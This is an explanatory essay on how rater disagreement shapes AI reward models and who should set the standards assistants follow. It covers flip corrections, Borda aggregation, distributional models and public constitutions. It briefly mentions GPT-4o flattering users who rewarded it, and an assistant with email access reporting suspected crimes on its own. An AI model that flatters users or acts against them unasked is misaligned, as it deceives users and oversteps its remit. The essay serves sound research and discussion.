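None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people either to state their own preferences or to apply guidelines, then showed them the same assistant responses again weeks later. Such an experiment would show how much guidelines improve stability, but not whether the labels reflect the raters' own preferences. If the guidelines require choosing the shorter greeting, a rater with no opinion about greetings can do so every time, and the label will reflect the guideline writer's preference.

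This is a good result for a developer who wants the assistant to follow the policy. A developer who wants to know what people prefer could instead define the words in the question and leave the answer open. Telling raters C and D that "helpful" means completing the user's task would resolve their misunderstanding without telling them which business plan is more complete. An "unsure" option would help rater A, who has to invent an answer without one. Rater B needs more time to think, or several questions about separate qualities, and may change their mind even then.

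Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15–20 repeats per rater enough for a reliable estimate, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true self-agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%, so a developer who dropped everyone below 70% would lose many ordinary raters by chance.

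## When raters disagree, what does the reward model learn?

A reward model learns how often each response won, but not why some raters chose the other one. Suppose 60% of votes favour the tobacco business plan and 40% favour the ethical questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only one gap between the two scores fits that split:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The gap is the same whether every rater leans mildly towards the plan, 60% of raters always choose the plan and 40% always choose the questions, or every rater wants the plan but mistakes flip 40% of the labels. A developer who knew the cause would choose a response to fit it. If mistakes explain the split, the assistant should write the plan, but if there are two camps, 40% of raters want the questions instead.

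The assistant can also end up far more one-sided than the raters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for what training aims at:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

A smaller β lets training move the assistant further from its starting behaviour. If the assistant was equally likely to give either response before training, a reward gap of 0.41 makes it choose the plan 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

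### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in two preference datasets for assistants. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked the better one as slightly or significantly better. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers derived preferences from these scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, but left out pairs where every preference was slight or a tie.

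*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that over 30% of examples in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of these cases. The 30% figure holds only for the datasets combined. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or about 31% overall.

The second figure doesn't match what the original study measured. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into four classes and ten categories:

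| Class | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
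| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts | 14% | 24% |

The "errors" are flaws in the responses, not mistakes by raters, although the paper's abstract uses the term "annotation errors". A rater who overlooks an invented fact makes a label error, but one who notices it and thinks it unimportant has a different view. A pair can also have several causes of disagreement, so the errors aren't "pure" and each column adds up to about 160%.

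Zhang and colleagues did not count raters' mistakes. They inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the prompts and responses, without asking the raters. When three of them classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Their claim that factors like length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements seems sound, but a rater can still misclick on a pair whose responses differ in length. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals divided its raters so much more often.

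Researchers have to ask raters to look again if they want to count label errors. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a different task, judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people labelled 500 items and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations without being told who had written them.

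Raters stood by 88.6% of their own explanations, but 37.6% of the items had at least one label that none of the raters who chose it still defended. Removing the explanations that raters rejected as their own errors raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, so errors accounted for some of the disagreement, but far from all of it. The items came from a dataset selected for disagreement. Raters could also read each other's explanations before reconsidering, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. That would be a bigger problem with preference labels, because a rater could be persuaded to abandon a preference that wasn't a mistake.

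### Which extra labels tell the explanations apart

If each pair of responses gets only one label, the developer can't tell which pairs divide people. A 60/40 split across many similar pairs might come from raters who would all agree on each pair, choosing the plan in some and the questions in others. Having several raters label each pair would show where they disagree.

However, even a large panel doesn't explain a split if each person votes once. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the balance of opinion but can't separate lasting disagreement from random variation or from raters who have no preference. Their results imply the following for four possible causes of the tobacco split:

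| Cause of the 60/40 split | Two raters disagree | One rater changes their answer on a repeat | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans mildly towards the plan | 48% | 48% | Possibly some |
| 60% always choose the plan, 40% the questions | 48% | 0% | None |
| Everyone wants the plan, but 40% of labels are flipped | 48% | 48% | None |
| 20% always choose the plan, and the rest toss a coin | 48% | 40% | 80% |

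Two raters disagree 48% of the time in every row, because 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting the rate at which raters contradict themselves leaves the persistent disagreement, which depends on who is answering. This is 48 percentage points for the two camps, 8 for the coin-tossers and 0 in the other rows. Letting raters state no preference then identifies the coin-tossers directly.

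In *Consistency is Key*, raters of offensive texts disagreed with one another about 32% of the time and with their own earlier answers about 26% of the time, which suggests that roughly a fifth of the disagreement between raters was persistent. The share could be quite different for preference labels.

Asking a rater to judge the same pair again can't distinguish a weak preference from random mistakes, since both can make the rater's answers equally inconsistent. A developer could mix in pairs with an obvious answer, such as a plan and a string of gibberish. If raters get 40% of these wrong too, mistakes are the likelier explanation. Repeating pairs also can't reveal that a rater misreads the instructions the same way every time, because that error produces answers as consistent as a firm opinion would. Asking raters for their reasons would help catch this error.

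Diagnosing a single pair this way would take many repeats. If a developer wants 95% confidence in how to treat the pair, and its true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs, the guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 15,000. That number covers the worst case, and their simulations recovered the right treatment with far fewer. Even so, repeats are better suited to estimating the persistent part across a whole topic.

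Developers can also learn how raters differ from labels they already collect if they record who gave each one. People in the same camp should make similar choices across many pairs of responses, for example on tobacco and gambling. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) used such patterns, again on the sentence task, to separate difficult items from lasting differences between raters. It found that some pairs of people consistently agreed or disagreed in their interpretations. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone can't identify types of rater, but rankings of three or more responses can help. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so their labels contained more information about rater types than a single choice would.

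Very small panels also make it hard to tell disagreement from error. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) excluded items with fewer than four raters because a lone dissenter among three might have misclicked. It cites an estimate that two raters making random mistakes on an item could be 100 times less likely than one. The ratio depends on how often raters make mistakes. If each of four raters independently errs 10% of the time, one mistake is only six times as likely as two.

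### How pooled preferences become a Borda count

With more than two responses, the reward model also has to combine the votes into one ranking. Suppose the tobacco request has three responses: the business plan (A), the same plan with a short health warning (B), and the ethical questions (C). Suppose also that 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
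|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B: plan with warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C: questions | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A wins a majority against each alternative, but the reward model gives B the highest score. It predicts that A would beat B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. No set of three scores can reproduce all the vote shares, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

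*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model's compromise between disagreeing raters ranks responses by their average win rate. In voting theory this is a Borda count, which gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. A real reward model has to generalise from limited data, so it will only approximate this ranking.

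Many people would call B a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the choice of B depends on C, which nobody ranks first, and collecting more data doesn't remove that dependence. If the developer had collected comparisons of only A and B, A would have won. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups in which raising a third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes the winner.

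They found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although each political group ranked it only second or third. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the winner.

Other training methods can favor a different response given the same votes. Nash learning from human feedback seeks a response, or a mixture of responses, that no alternative beats by a majority, so it would choose A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by how far they can fall short of the best achievable average benefit to users. It finds that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee, while ordinary RLHF's shortfall has no limit if developers don't sample the compared responses independently.

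Average benefit is hard to measure because a vote doesn't record how much the rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns not to mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users have higher incomes and prefer other content. Suppose 80% of students prefer a response without the grant by 1 point, and 20% prefer one with it by 5. Mentioning the grant benefits students by 0.2 points on average. But if students choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the response without it wins 59% of votes.

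Asking people to repeat the same comparison could reveal these strengths, because someone with a 5-point preference almost never changes their answer, while someone with a 1-point preference does so fairly often. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit that the developer wants to detect. One of their methods needs only a constant number of repeats on average. They assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known amount of randomness and answer each repeat independently. Independence is doubtful if people remember their last answer. Repeats are also scarce in existing data. Aiyer and Shao note that one public chatbot voting site had collected 240,000 votes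 from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour the plain plan pretend to rank the responses A, C, B, B's average win rate falls to 40% and A wins with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to bother, but an organised group could do this on a public voting site.

### Correcting labels that may be wrong

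Developers who think that the 40% are mistakes can try to remove their effect. The usual starting point is an assumed flip rate, ε. If the true share of votes for the plan is q, flips change the observed share to p = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q). Solving for q gives:

q = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training loss that builds in this correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. It takes the normal penalty, subtracts a share of the penalty for the reversed label, and rescales the result:

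corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

Majority voting also magnifies a lead, though it does so without assuming a flip rate. The table shows what happens to the 60/40 split under different treatments:

| Treatment | Share for the plan after treatment | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use every vote | 60% | 0.41 |
| Take the majority of three votes | 65% | 0.61 |
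| Take the majority of five votes | 68% | 0.77 |
| Correct for 20% flips | 67% | 0.69 |
| Correct for 40% flips | 100% | No limit |

These treatments suit prescriptive annotation. If one policy determines the right answer and raters apply it correctly more often than not, a majority is more reliable than a single rater. Coyne similarly argues that a single yes-or-no result makes sense when raters stand in for the designers or judge an objective fact, while a percentage is better for measuring a community's standards. A developer should still read the dissenting labels before correcting them, in case the policy has a gap.

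In descriptive data, the correction can erase a minority view. If 20% of people sincerely prefer the ethical questions and the developer assumes that 20% of labels were flipped, the corrected share for the plan is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 100%. Any minority up to the size of the assumed flip rate disappears, and larger minorities shrink. According to the guide, flip rates of 5–20% are realistic, so a setting in that range could remove a view held by one person in five.

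More recent methods estimate which individual labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary with the prompt and the two responses, but assumes that a "general human intention model" underlies everyone's choices. Under that assumption, a minority's votes on a political question count as flipped labels. Estimating flips separately for each pair could make this problem worse, because the correction would be strongest on the topics where people disagree most.

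*PLC-DPO* (2026) tested a correction method after deliberately flipping 20% of the labels in a preference dataset. The method gave the flipped labels an average 47% probability of being wrong, and the untouched labels 20%. It can therefore identify flips better than chance, but because there were four times as many untouched labels, they accounted for about 62% of the summed probabilities. The test can't show which of these untouched labels were wrong to begin with and which were reasonable minority choices, though both may have been present. Delaying the correction, by lengthening the initial phase of ordinary training from 7% to 30%, raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6.

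*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps most labels at full weight and gives less weight to those most likely to be wrong. At every rate of label flipping tested, a separate reward model rated the resulting assistant's answers above those of an assistant trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. Undoing the flips would not by itself explain this advantage. The original labels may also have contained errors, or giving less weight to doubtful pairs may help for other reasons. Because a reward model judged the answers, the result doesn't show that people with minority preferences would like them.

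Randomly flipping labels may not do much harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.3% to 75.7%. Systematic errors are more damaging, and tests that flip labels at random are a poor guide to their effects.

Some developers remove disagreement before training. *HelpSteer2* collected up to five ratings per response but kept only the three closest to one another, and its quality checks excluded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that some differences reflect individual preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also uses the three closest ratings. It excludes a pair from reward-model training if even these differ by more than two points, because the pair is "overly subjective" or raters may have missed something.

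When five raters each choose between two responses, at least three must agree, so keeping the closest three votes would make every pair look unanimous. The HelpSteer ratings have more than two levels, so some disagreement remains. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links majority labels in hate-speech data to classifiers that are overconfident on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The paper hypothesizes that this extends to reward models.

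### Soft labels and score distributions

For descriptive data, the simplest alternative is a soft label. The developer records the tobacco pair as 0.6 for the plan and 0.4 for the questions, and the training penalty becomes:

−0.6 × ln P(plan) − 0.4 × ln P(questions)

This penalty is lowest when the model predicts 60%, which again gives a gap of 0.41. Using all the individual votes has the same effect. Soft labels avoid the exaggerated lead that majority voting produces, but they don't record who disagreed or why. The assistant may also still give the plan 98% of the time.

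They also don't guarantee that a reward model will recognise divisive pairs it hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority labels from MultiPref, and it gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed and 80% when they diverged. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident about both kinds of pair without learning to tell them apart. Model raters had a similar problem. One picked a winner in 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs where people agreed.

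Distributional reward models, another remedy for descriptive data, predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The simplest version predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the chance that the first response wins as:

P(first chosen) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% share fits both an average gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and an average gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore argues that pairwise labels alone can't determine both the gap and the spread. It adds coarse quality labels such as good, normal and bad to fix the scale, and reports clear improvements over other methods.

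Zhang and colleagues used more detailed votes, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. They measured how often a model ranked a diverging pair as more divisive than a pair that raters agreed on, where guessing gives 50%. On MultiPref, this rose from 46% for the ordinary model to 62% for one that predicted averages and spreads, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of 1–5 scores reached 65%, up from 48%, but its accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 68.3% to 65.9%. These gains are useful, but both models still ranked more than a third of such comparisons wrongly, so their rankings alone aren't enough to decide which labels to protect.

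A normal distribution, with its single average and spread, also can't represent two camps of raters because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that raters' scores often form separate clusters or gather at opposite extremes. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and did so more often on examples where people disagreed more.

Distributions can also reveal that a dataset mixes labels collected under different instructions. Anthropic's raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, but developers who pool the labels lose track of which question each rater answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and on both combined, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers.

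| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the bottom 1% of the predicted range, so a response does well only if it scores acceptably under nearly every interpretation. Using this score roughly halved the ordinary combined model's failure rate but slightly reduced accuracy. The same rule could be a poor choice for taste labels, because it would favour responses that nobody dislikes over those that some people love. If a developer knows which instruction produced each label, recording it is simpler than inferring it from the spread of scores.

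### Groups and juries

Score distributions show that raters disagree, but not which raters. A developer who knows each rater's group can train a reward model for each group and decide how to combine them. Worst-group methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF, choose the response whose lowest group score is highest. A developer can also train a separate reward model for each user.

Suppose 60% of users give the tobacco plan 10 points and the other 40% give it 3, while everyone gives 6 to the version with a warning. The plain plan has the higher average, 7.2 against 6. A worst-group rule picks the version with a warning because its lowest group score is 6, compared with 3 for the plain plan.

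Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons don't fix where each group's scale starts. Adding 5 points to all of the second group's scores changes none of its preferences, but raises its scores to 8 for the plain plan and 11 for the version with a warning. The lowest score from any group is now 8 for the plain plan and 6 for the version with a warning, so the worst-group rule switches to the plain plan. The average still favours the plain plan by 1.2 points. They conclude that only averages, weighted or not, give a stable answer from comparisons. The objection is convincing for pairwise data, but a developer could avoid it by asking every group to rate responses on a scale with a shared meaning, such as "unacceptable" at zero.

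Learning the average also requires information about raters. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons don't provide enough of it, but that a second label from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user labels every pair, they can construct a loss that gives the right answer with enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Training separate reward models makes better use of the data but takes more resources.

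Both rules suit descriptive annotation because they treat each group's preferences as legitimate, but neither guarantees that the assistant's answers will vary. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method can account for diverse raters and still reduce several acceptable responses to one.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for choosing explicitly whose views count, developed for toxic comments, not assistant preferences. The operator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with an equal number from each of four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new comment, and combines the predictions. It can also show how the jurors split and what change in the jury's make-up would reverse the verdict.

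Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the system. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors implicit in the original dataset, and changed 14% of the classifications. The model's average error in predicting individual jurors' labels was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on aggregated labels. It also predicted the aggregated labels better, with an error of 0.27 compared with the standard model's 0.41.

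Using this approach for assistants would require many labels per rater, a record of who gave each one, and the personal details the jury is supposed to balance. When Zhang and colleagues began their study, most public preference datasets had only one rater per item or published only aggregated labels. A jury is also limited by its raters' labels. If the only older woman in the dataset often misclicked, the model would learn to predict her misclicks and count them as the views of older women.

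## Who should set the standard, the developer or the people asked?

An operator who picks a jury decides whose views count, and so does a developer who drops outlying ratings or treats a fifth of the votes as mistakes. Some people think developers should make these decisions openly, by writing a standard and answering for the results. Others think the public should have a say, because people disagree about how assistants should behave and nobody elected the companies that build them.

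### The case for control

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec partly to help people tell intended behaviour from a fault. If an assistant lectures a user who asked for a tobacco business plan, the user can point to the spec and report the lecture as a bug. If OpenAI had trained the assistant on raters' preferences alone, the user could only say that the lecture was annoying. OpenAI adds that explicit policies reduce variation between similar prompts. Publishing them also constrains the company, since it has to make any change to the rules explicit.

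Caputo likewise prefers a written constitution to the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers, because the public can read it and argue about it. Outsiders can also test whether a company's models follow its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice. Both models are old now, but the method would work on any model whose developer publishes a standard.

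A developer's standard also makes it clear who is to blame if an assistant causes harm. If raters decide for themselves, the developer can say it had good reason not to interfere, and Coyne warns that nobody may then be accountable.

Most of these arguments support a public, written standard, but don't show that the developer should write it. People could read and audit a constitution drafted by a citizens' assembly as easily as one written by the developer. Only the argument about responsibility clearly supports having the developer write the standard.

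Being able to read a standard also doesn't give people a say in it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the company's *Model Spec* (2025), and the public can send feedback, but stakeholders from different parts of the company approve the final text. This is in some tension with the document's commitment to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

### The case for pluralism

Pluralists start from the point that reasonable people disagree on some questions even after careful thought. OpenAI accepts that assistants often face such questions, and it begins its account of the 2025 survey by saying that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. A developer that picks one answer imposes it on people who had no part in the choice. Coyne sees a risk of elitism and paternalism here, because an arbitrary few decide.

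Xu, Santosh and Plank take the argument furthest in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They argue that researchers first threw disagreement away as noise, then kept it as a signal that could improve their models, and should now treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. On this view, a developer should preserve sincere disagreement even if a model trained on majority labels would do just as well on every test.

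Under one proposal, developers would define the population they want to represent, recruit from it by quota, and publish each rater's labels. When they must choose one answer, they would follow the majority and record the dissents, as courts do. An assistant has to respond to the tobacco request, for example, but the developer could record why 40% of raters wanted the ethical questions raised and reopen the decision later.

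Xu, Santosh and Plank assert that preserving disagreement has intrinsic value more than they argue for it. Many of their reasons are practical, such as better safety evaluation and models that represent more people. They also limit the claim to "legitimate" disagreement, so somebody has to decide which disagreements qualify. Even if a dataset preserves every minority view, an assistant trained on it can still give all its users the majority's answer.

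Their proposed measure of "minority regret" would show that last problem. It compares how well a minority fares with how well it would fare under a model aligned with it. In the earlier example, 40% of users gave the plain tobacco plan 3 points and the version with a health warning 6. If those are the only two responses available, an assistant that always writes the plain plan gives each of these users a regret of 3 points.

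Kirk and colleagues point out that one group's values can still dominate when annotators are asked an open question. The people who answer are often a narrow group, such as a few US crowdworkers or the enthusiasts who vote on chatbot sites, and their values then shape the assistant for everyone else. Kirk and colleagues think this could be more dangerous than an explicit company policy because it is harder to see.

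Suppose a country divides evenly into two groups. The business plan is preferred by 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, so 55% of the country prefers it. If four in five raters come from the second group, the plan gets only 40% of the votes, and the reward model learns to favour the ethical questions. The developer could restore the 55% by counting each vote from the first group 2.5 times and each vote from the second 0.625 times. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend corrections of this kind. But the developer needs to know which group each label came from, and weighting can't recover the views of a group that has no raters.

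The two sides disagree less about extreme cases. Kirk and colleagues expect raters to agree that an assistant shouldn't help anyone take a life, whether or not the instructions mention it. Human rights declarations protect the right to life but don't settle whether it rules out abortion. Pluralists can therefore accept some fixed limits, though someone still has to decide what those limits are.

### Three roles for raters

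Part of the dispute arises because developers rarely say what their raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every response. A rater comparing the tobacco responses should ask which one OpenAI would choose, and OpenAI can overrule any label it disagrees with.

When designers treat labels as evidence, they use raters to learn something they don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a plan describes tobacco law correctly, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a lecture insulting. Designers who disagree with the raters have a reason to reconsider their own view.

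Under the authority model, raters help decide because of who they are, whether or not the designers think they are right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone rater doesn't have this standing, but a representative group might if the developer agrees to let it decide. One objection is that raters work for the developer and so can't be independent of it. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that operate independently of them. The comparison works only if the developer commits in advance to letting the panel decide, since a company can drop a panel more easily than a government can abolish an agency established by law.

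Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' labels, or measure agreement | A single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Measure agreement | A single verdict |
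| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Avoid both checks | A percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be unable to produce this?" | Avoid both checks | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Comparing raters' labels with the designers' own makes sense if the raters' job is to reproduce the designers' judgments. Using the majority's answer as the single label works well when there is one right answer, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five raters is right 84% of the time, and a vote among eleven is right 92% of the time.

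On the question of authority, Coyne leaves the choice of method to arguments about fairness. Majority rule is the usual way to settle a vote. The losers have more reason to accept it if they can expect to win on other questions, which a permanent minority can't expect.

### When developers mix the roles

Extension and authority contradict each other. A developer can't claim that raters spoke for the public after screening them for agreement with its staff and overruling them when they disagreed. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters can't follow both the designers' opinion and an independent standard when the two differ. Coyne allows an exception only when the designers want to match the community's view, because raters who follow that view also serve the designers.

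Evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts select jurors at random.

Careless mixing leads to what Coyne calls self-defeat, in which parts of the process work against each other. A developer that wants to learn community standards but removes raters who disagree with its staff will mostly learn what its staff think. Coyne finds minor cases in both of the 2022 papers. OpenAI used InstructGPT's raters mainly to extend its researchers' judgment, but it also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, a question that suits the evidence role. This criticism seems too strong, because the researchers may have wanted the labels to reflect what those groups find offensive, which would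 fall under Coyne's own exception.

Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave raters to choose their own role. Some guess at company policy, some guess at public opinion, and others vote for what they think is right. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement in many datasets. The Twitter experiment points to a simpler explanation, at least for hate speech: most raters with little guidance probably chose the same role and gave their own opinion.

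The last failure Coyne describes is misattribution, which Coyne considers particularly serious. It occurs when a developer's public account of the process doesn't match what the developer did. A company might say that experts or the public made a decision that its own staff controlled, and so appear less responsible for any harm that followed.

### How the roles fit the two paradigms

Extension resembles prescriptive annotation and authority resembles descriptive annotation, but only loosely. A developer can extend its own judgment without guidelines by hiring people who already think like its staff and asking what they prefer. Representatives of the public can exercise authority by writing a standard that other raters apply prescriptively.

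The question "Would most people find this offensive?" fits neither paradigm well. Raters predict other people's reactions rather than giving their own view or applying a written standard.

When a label is evidence about a fact, neither the developer nor the people asked set the standard. Suppose a doctor judges whether an assistant recommended the right dose of a medicine. The doctor isn't stating a preference, and if two doctors disagree, the developer needs to find out who is right. But the developer's opinion doesn't determine the correct dose either. If the guidelines contain a wrong figure, a prescriptive rater should apply it anyway, while a rater giving evidence should report the mistake.

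The two frameworks can also classify the same labels differently. In 2022, DeepMind had raters check an assistant's responses against rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". DeepMind wrote the rules, which makes the labels prescriptive and suggests they belong under extension. Coyne puts them under evidence, because whether a response offers financial advice seems objective. Both readings are reasonable, since DeepMind chose the rules, but checking for violations is closer to fact-finding.

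Coyne would choose the annotators' role according to what makes an answer right. Annotators provide evidence about factual accuracy and also about offensiveness, where the evidence concerns the community's views. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, a developer can use extension or authority. Coyne would leave tone mostly to the developer (extension), but would give the public a binding say (authority) on whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

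Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each raise several kinds of question, so Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for different qualities. Somebody then has to weigh the qualities against one another. Coyne applies the same three roles to that decision, but in practice the developer chooses who makes it.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences are the right target for alignment. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people value, and that a preference isn't acceptable just because someone has it. In their view, an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake should help negotiate those norms.

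The same person can give different answers to "Which response do you like?" and "What should an assistant do here?" For example, users who clicked thumbs-up on GPT-4o's flattery might agree that an assistant shouldn't flatter people. Similarly, a client may enjoy hearing that a weak case is strong, but a good lawyer still gives an honest assessment.

One objection is that negotiation brings personal preferences back in, since people bargain for what they want and some have more bargaining power than others. But people negotiating a shared rule also have to give reasons that others could accept, and a rule against flattery is easier to defend to everyone than a personal liking for compliments.

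A harder problem is that a general-purpose assistant has no settled role. Lawyers and doctors have professional codes, but an assistant may draft a contract, comfort someone after a death and write a limerick on the same day. A business consultant's norms support writing the tobacco plan straight away, while a doctor's support mentioning cancer. Norms also don't settle which of two acceptable limericks is funnier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a good assistant follows the user's taste in such cases, but the developer would still need to collect preferences.

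### Asking the public before writing the rules

An assistant could have consistent rules with some public backing if the public helps write a standard that models or raters then apply to every response. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had Americans vote on rules for a chatbot and trained a model on the result. OpenAI used its 2025 survey to propose changes to the Model Spec. Hitzig and colleagues later turned the same participants' judgments into the CoVal criteria for individual prompts.

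| Project | Participants | What they did | Result | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Voted on rules and proposed their own | A constitution and an experimental model | The researchers |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked responses and gave reasons | Changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal review |
| Hitzig and colleagues | The same people | Rated criteria and wrote their own | Two sets of criteria for 986 prompts | OpenAI's researchers |

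None of these groups fully represented the people who use assistants. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to US adults on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match on race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

OpenAI chose the prompts and required participants to read English. About a third of participants lived in the US. For each prompt, a model wrote three responses to cover a range of opinions, and GPT-4o added a fourth. Participants could therefore rank only positions the models had produced, though they could explain what was missing. OpenAI had already run pilot studies of similar size, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

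### Turning many views into one standard

Huang and colleagues collected votes on Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules they thought training couldn't implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That last reason is now outdated, because an assistant that can send email could report a crime.

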